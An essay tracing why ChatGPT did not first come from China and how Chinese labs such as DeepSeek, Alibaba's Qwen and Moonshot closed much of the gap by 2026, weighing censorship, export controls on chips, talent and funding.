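The usual explanation for how censorship could have hindered building a Chinese ChatGPT is that it limited training data. Lauren Hurcombe, a technology lawyer at DLA Piper, told Agence France-Presse that Chinese companies had "significantly less data resources for training purposes" because of restrictions on the internet. But the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites for ordinary users, evidently did not keep Reddit out of Ernie's training data. A reader of Language Log pointed out that technology companies have the skill to get round the firewall and the connections to get permission. The reader thought the companies had not known how valuable the extra text would be.

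Censorship could also damage a model after pretraining. In early 2024 Nancy Yu looked for signs of this in an experiment for ChinaTalk. Yu described two layers of control. Developers train a model to prefer approved answers, and a keyword filter then cuts off the conversation if a forbidden name or topic appears.

Yu questioned four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qianwen (Qwen), Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi. Yu tested the first three through both their companies' Chinese services and versions on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models where the keyword filters do not apply. Yu tested Yi only on Hugging Face. The models had to agree or disagree with seven statements, including one on whether the government should punish people for mocking national leaders. Yu then asked open questions in English and Chinese and compared the answers with GPT-4's.

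DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line on both sites, while Yi's were liberal and apparently uncensored. Qianwen's and Baichuan's answers varied with the site and the language. When asked whether China has the rule of law, Qianwen answered sensibly on Hugging Face but produced nonsense on Alibaba's own service, including a reference to "the rule of Frosty". But all four models criticized China's semiconductor policy competently. Yu concluded that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT when a question did not trigger censorship.

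The experiment was small. Some models gave opposite answers when Yu repeated a question in the same language, so it is hard to tell censorship from chance with only seven statements. One result was the opposite of what Chinese censorship would lead one to expect. On Hugging Face, Qianwen refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump, but it wrote the speech on the Chinese service. Nearly all of the questions concerned politics, law or policy, so the experiment could not show whether censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming.

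In a later, larger test, three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. ChinaFile reported that R1 gave no answer to fewer than 2% of the questions. More often it gave an evasive or propagandistic reply, and over 11% of the answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago argued that the damage would spread beyond politics, because censorship also shapes the text a model learns from. That is plausible, but neither test measured it. There is good evidence that censorship spoils political answers, but only weak evidence that it prevents a company from building a capable model.

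### Fear of releasing one

The claim about release has stronger support. Nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write, so forbidden output is harder to block than a forbidden page is to remove from a search engine. Rui Ma, founder of the consulting firm Tech Buzz China, told Matsakis that it was much harder for Chinese companies to "just throw something out into the wild". Graham Webster of Stanford wondered how long Baidu's chatbot could last before someone got it to produce something forbidden.

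A company in Hangzhou launched the chatbot ChatYuan on 3 February 2023 and suspended it six days later. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) reports that users found the chatbot had a keyword filter and would not discuss Xi Jinping. But it also wrote, in words that no filter would catch, that China suffered from weak investment and a severe property bubble and that the outlook was "not optimistic". The company first said that ChatYuan had broken regulations, and later that it was down for maintenance. Nobody has established that the answer about the economy caused the suspension, although many users assumed so. One Weibo user told people to stop asking why China had no ChatGPT: "Even if we have it, can you use it? Do you dare use it?"

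Later that month, the press reported that regulators had told Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP* describes a wider warning against releasing any product like ChatGPT, for fear of American "disinformation". The narrower version is more plausible, since Baidu presented its own chatbot a few weeks later. That order would, if anything, have helped Chinese developers by keeping out an American competitor.

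China's formal rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require such services to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state authority or threatens national security. Before a public release, a developer must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also include a promise to encourage innovation. Though strict, they gave companies a legal way to release a chatbot. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August, and by early 2024 the regulator had approved 40 models and applications, according to Yu.

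All of this happened after ChatGPT came out, and there is little evidence about the years before. *Uncomfortably close*, a magazine article on Chinese AI, reports that Baidu had experimented with language models for years but was "hesitant" to release ERNIE to the public. That supports the explanation that companies feared the censors, though the article gives no reason for the hesitation. Google also kept its chatbot from the general public until 2023, even though it had no censor to worry about.

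But Baidu had already released an image generator that blocked requests for pictures of Tiananmen Square or Xi, and it offered a dialogue model on its developer platform without screening applicants. So the company was willing to take some risk when it expected a small audience or could filter the output. Nobody in the debate named a Chinese chatbot as good as ChatGPT that a company had finished by 2022 but not released.

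Fear of release may have affected development earlier and less visibly. If managers expected that they could never open a chatbot to the public, they had little reason to pay people to make a model pleasant to talk to. This would help explain the lack of Chinese work on training with human feedback. But human feedback is also a good way to teach a model what not to say, so a company worried about censors had an extra reason to try it. Without testimony from the people who made these decisions, it is hard to know which mattered more.

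### Chips

Fifty-four days before ChatGPT's release, on 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100.

OpenAI had published its training method that March, so a Chinese laboratory that started work then would have had seven months to buy chips freely. The Tsinghua team had finished GLM-130B by July. The model still lacked human-feedback training, which takes little computing power. By OpenAI's figures, the instruction training of its largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

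Even after October, the controls did not immediately constrain Chinese companies, which had rushed to stockpile chips before the announcement. In November, Dou Shen, who ran Baidu's cloud business, told investors that the impact would be "quite limited in the near future". Dou had an interest in reassuring them, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who did not, also told Matsakis that the controls were unlikely to put China at a significant disadvantage over the next few years. Alibaba's shortened PLUG run suggests that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power before October 2022, but American law did not cause that shortage.

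The controls better explain why catching up might be slow. At a conference in Shanghai in early 2023, Zheng Weimin of Tsinghua said that China would need "tens of thousands of A100 chips" to build its own ChatGPT. Yang Fan, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, said the price of an A100 had risen by 50% in two weeks. Zhang and Cao reported both remarks in *China’s ChatGPT ambitions must overcome US trade restrictions on advanced AI chips*. Zheng's figure is far above the 768 chips that trained GLM-130B, and makes more sense for a larger model or a service with many millions of users. Jiang and Feng, in *ChatGPT has grabbed headlines but developing a Chinese competitor will face censorship*, reported that answering a high volume of questions could cost millions of dollars a day. In 2022, though, a Chinese company could have started with a small public trial, as OpenAI did with its "research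 preview".

### The launch of Ernie Bot

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, showed only recordings of the chatbot summarising the plot of a science fiction novel and solving a simple equation. Baidu's shares fell as much as 10% during the event, then recovered the next day after analysts at Citigroup and elsewhere tried the chatbot and liked it.

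Weerasekara and Ricci (2023), in *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race*, a report for AFP, blamed both chips and censorship for the poor showing. But they describe the stockpiling and quote Dou Shen's reassurance, which weakens their case about chips. Baidu also designed some of its own AI chips. The demonstration came five months after the controls began, and it is hard to see how they could have harmed it by then.

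Censorship better explains Baidu's use of recordings. Weerasekara and Ricci wrote that Baidu had used recordings and simple questions to avoid answers that were politically or factually wrong. In the following months, testers found that Ernie Bot refused questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and Xinjiang, and sometimes restarted the conversation. But a company that feared ordinary mistakes would also have preferred a recording. Li admitted on stage that the model was "not perfect" and said Baidu was releasing it because the market demanded it. Sheehan gave AFP the simpler explanation that Baidu had lacked time, since OpenAI had probably spent as long just testing GPT-4 as Baidu had spent building Ernie Bot.

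## How DeepSeek and Qwen reopened the question, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video, and people in China asked why it, like ChatGPT, had not come from China. Global Times reported that many social media users thought Sora had exposed a growing gap with the United States. Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 thought Chinese models were close to GPT-3.5 but a year and a half behind GPT-4, only slightly less than the two years he had estimated in 2023. According to ECNS (2024), Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the AI company iFlytek, saw no need to be "overly anxious" because Sora only applied the basic abilities of GPT-4 to video. But Chinese companies had not yet matched GPT-4, so this was little reassurance.

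ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, admitted that its video generators were well behind. Few companies hold more video, so a shortage of raw data probably doesn't explain the lag.

China Daily put the question to Liu Dongmei, Party secretary of a government think tank on science and technology strategy. She said Chinese companies were "slightly lagging" because they lacked computing power, high-level talent and investment. Most of these reasons had already come up in 2023, though computing power now came first. She wanted better chips, more people doing basic research, and a market in which companies quickly find profitable uses for AI and reinvest the profits in their models. Critics in 2023 had blamed this same hurry to make money for China's failure to produce ChatGPT.

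Kai-Fu Lee had once expected China to win through its data. In May 2024 he said that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to give the public a "ChatGPT moment" (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*). Lee was launching a rival assistant at the time, so he had a reason to judge the others harshly. But he also expected his own company, 01.AI, to be "steps behind" when GPT-5 arrived, and planned to compete on price.

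### Liang Wenfeng's explanation

That same month DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, started a price war by charging so little for its V2 model that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices. V2 cost about one-seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was still making a small profit. Liang had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. He explained his thinking in two long interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, which are among the most useful evidence on the 2023 debate.

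于's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023) shows how much computing power High-Flyer had before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, thirteen times the number used to train GLM-130B. No more than five companies in China had that many processors. Liang said GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a great deal of computing power, but that most people did not understand the purchase at the time.

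At least one Chinese organisation, High-Flyer, had the chips, the money and some capable engineers more than a year before ChatGPT, but it did not build a chatbot. It began hiring for its language model team at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. This is strong evidence against a lack of chips as the reason ChatGPT didn't come from China in 2022. It also fits Jeffrey Ding's view that Chinese laboratories committed serious resources only after someone else had shown that an idea worked. High-Flyer's main business was trading, but Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips.

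ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives a full translation of Liang's second interview, from July 2024. In it, he said that for thirty years Chinese technology companies had let others invent and had concentrated on making money from the results. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, investors and large companies decided that they were too far behind and turned to applications. He said China lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, and that the problem was "definitely not capital".

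A year earlier he had said that venture capital firms were wary of DeepSeek because they wanted products and a quick exit. The two remarks are compatible if China had plenty of money but little of it for open-ended research, which is close to what Mi Lei meant by a shortage of patient capital. DeepSeek avoided this problem because High-Flyer funded the company.

"Confidence" is hard to test, because a company may copy others out of self-doubt or lack of ability. DeepSeek's V2 is one case. As a language model writes, it keeps a record in memory of the text so far. DeepSeek's researchers found a way to compress this record to between 5% and 13% of its usual size, which makes the model cheaper to run. The idea came from a young researcher's own interest, and a team spent months making it work. Another AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have stopped such a project at the start.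 That reluctance is the "architectural superstition" the December 2022 blog post had complained about, and DeepSeek's success suggests the complaint was fair.

Liang also said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. He described most of them as new graduates of leading universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees, or people a few years out of university. He did not publish a list of its members, and an employer may be tempted to tell a patriotic story about his staff. If he was right, Chinese universities were already producing people who could do this work, which weakens the simplest version of the talent explanation. But Zhang Zhihua had also argued that students can learn large-scale engineering only on large machines. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without asking permission, so the company gave its staff the access that Zhang thought most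 students lacked.

Liang said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He estimated that the best Chinese teams needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones, even before counting any difference in the number of chips. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

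### What V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the first export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
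| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including instruction-following | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The famous figure of $5.6 million is the number of GPU hours in one successful training run multiplied by an assumed hourly rental price. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed runs and the price of buying a cluster, so it is not the cost of creating DeepSeek. Likewise, Ji Yichao's figure of $4 million for a run at GPT-3's scale was not the cost of creating OpenAI.

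Some people doubted the chip-hours too, but they look plausible. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this kind. V3 was still remarkably efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better.

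It is less certain how many chips DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cited the analyst Dylan Patel's estimate of more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting put the total at the equivalent of about 20,000, most of them only just delivered. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and DeepSeek has confirmed neither.

V3 weakens the claim that the export controls would keep Chinese companies far behind the leading models. The controls may still have had an effect, since Liang wanted more chips and DeepSeek had to work on efficiency measures that a better-resourced laboratory could skip.

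### R1 and the path OpenAI had opened

R1, released in January 2025, made DeepSeek famous. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, which Zhang had named in 2023 as a weak subject in Chinese universities. R1 surprised investors so much that Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company in American history.

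OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the first publicly available closed model with an equal score. That gap was much shorter than the two years between GPT-3 and GLM-130B, but DeepSeek was still following OpenAI, which had already shown that such a product was possible.

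The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo made the same distinction in an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He said R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but a development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, and that such development could matter more. This is a sensible reply to people who valued only originality. Liang Zheng's 2023 complaint that no Chinese company was going from 0 to 1 still mostly holds, because DeepSeek's memory-saving design, though original, was for a kind of model that Google and OpenAI had already established.

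DeepSeek may also be an unusual company. Jordan Schneider pointed out in *DeepSeek*, a ChinaTalk discussion of what R1 meant, that the company resembled the early OpenAI, with a small team and a young chief executive who was in no hurry to earn money. The same discussion included a warning against reading a larger pattern into DeepSeek's success.

### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen is the better test of whether DeepSeek was an exception. Alibaba is the kind of large, profit-seeking internet company that Xiao Fang and others blamed in 2023, and it had stopped training its PLUG model early in 2021.

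Alibaba began releasing open-weight Qwen models, which anyone may download and run, in August 2023. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, described some of the decisions behind them at a Beijing conference in January 2026 (translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). His team had built a small 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments. He thought it was almost unusable, but a junior colleague persuaded him to release it because students with little computing power needed something to experiment on to graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a slightly larger model, and the Qwen family grew.

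Lin's team at first thought Chinese and English were enough. Some Korean developers then told him that Qwen did not understand Korean at all, which he found easy to fix. Users in Pakistan asked for Urdu. Qwen3, released in 2025, covers 119 languages and dialects, though Lin said African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect. The team evidently could gather text from well beyond the Chinese web, which further weakens the 2023 explanation about poor Chinese data.

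By September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also found that 63% of the new adapted models on the site that month were based on Chinese models. Over the year to August 2025, however, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads, only slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. These figures cover one site, and a download does not show that anyone put the model to serious use.

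On 4 December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The best Chinese models shared first place with the leading closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can tune a model to win such votes. Still, Xu Chenggang was clearly wrong to predict that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT. The Stanford brief also lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models, so their success does not depend on Liang's character or High-Flyer's money.

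Qwen shows that a Chinese internet company with commercial targets could build excellent models once the goal was clear, but not whether such a company would have chosen that goal on its own.

### Did the state make DeepSeek?

After DeepSeek became famous, people disagreed about whether Chinese policy deserved the credit. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support played a substantial role in the growth of open-weight models but was not the only cause. That conclusion is about the whole industry, and DeepSeek fits it less well than most companies do. A private hedge fund paid for the company and its chips, and the state took an interest later. Officials invited Liang to a symposium on government policy in January 2025, after V3 was released, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

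DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in May 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan. The other investors included Tencent and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

Minutes and a transcript of a meeting with investors leaked that July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them, but the company seems to have taken the leak seriously. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that it suspended its next funding round within days. In Momentum Works' (2026) translation, Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent" and that DeepSeek must therefore earn its own money. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* advises against taking this literally,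 since Liang was reassuring investors about his financial discipline. It also finds him fairly settled in the role of national champion.

The best argument that the state mattered is that DeepSeek hired its researchers from Chinese universities, which depend heavily on public money. But laboratories with more direct state backing hired from the same universities and had not produced anything with R1's impact.

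The choice of Hangzhou also puzzled people, because Beijing had BAAI, Tsinghua and Zhipu. Liang had studied AI at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, a common reason for a founder to settle in a city. Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab are also there. Several other Chinese cities had engineers and official support too, but High-Flyer was in Hangzhou.

### Doubts at the top

At the January 2026 conference, several of the people who built China's models were cautious, even though the models were at the height of their reputation. When the moderator asked how likely a Chinese team was to lead the world in three to five years, Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. (*China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, by Liu for CNN, gives his figure as "below 20 percent".) He thought American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and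 spent much of it on research for the next generation of models. Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers.

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, warned that success with open models might be misleading, because the strongest American models were closed. He said the gap "might still be widening".

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful and thought the probability quite high. But his diagnosis was much like those offered in 2023. He said Chinese researchers preferred safe problems and could usually master a method within months once someone had proved that it worked. Too few, he thought, would take up questions that might have no answer, such as how a model could keep learning after its training. He also thought China gave too much weight to leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less about them, though he added that laboratories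 within each country differed a great deal. Yao had worked in both countries, so he is a better witness than most on research habits.

In 2024 Liang had talked mainly about confidence and originality, but in the leaked minutes he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said the largest American models used roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions for China's most advanced, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even with all the money it had just raised. He was speaking to investors, who might be expected to pay for more chips, so the change may partly reflect his audience. But Lin had said much the same in January without seeking investment.

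Liang expected the talent shortage to pass in two or three years, as earlier shortages of web engineers had. He was more worried about training data that people write or label by hand. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. Chinese companies had taken it seriously for only about six months, he said, while OpenAI and Anthropic had started much earlier. Contractors had produced the same kind of data for InstructGPT by writing and ranking answers. If the transcript is accurate, the part of ChatGPT's recipe with the least sign of Chinese work in 2022 was still a weakness for Chinese companies in 2026. Liang also complained that too many Chinese companies were training the same kind of model and spreading scarce resources thin, which is close to what Xiao had called involution.

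### The gap in December 2026

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka measured its lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The lag was 93 days on 3 December, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Another index from the same testing company briefly ranked Kimi ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in October in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

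Other measures are less favorable. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found an average lag of four months since January, which it compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, which suggests that developers had prepared for the tests they could see. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

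According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek itself was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders. This estimate is larger than Raschka's partly because DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese model. Liang may also have been counting models that American companies had built but not released, which Raschka's method leaves out. The upper end of DeepSeek's estimate, 18 months, is at least as long as the shortest estimate of how far Chinese laboratories had trailed GPT-3, but all the other measures give a much smaller gap.

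The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported that when Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, it had to stop taking new subscribers after three days because it could not serve them all. Releasing the weights is partly a way round the shortage of computing power, because it lets other companies run the model on their own machines.

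Chinese chips are beginning to help. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the technology outlet TechNode. Using chips to answer users is easier than using them to train a leading model, and investors at the leaked meeting asked most about training on Chinese chips. Huawei and its partners had trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021. According to Liang, Huawei's newest systems match Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, and the main difficulty is making enough of them.
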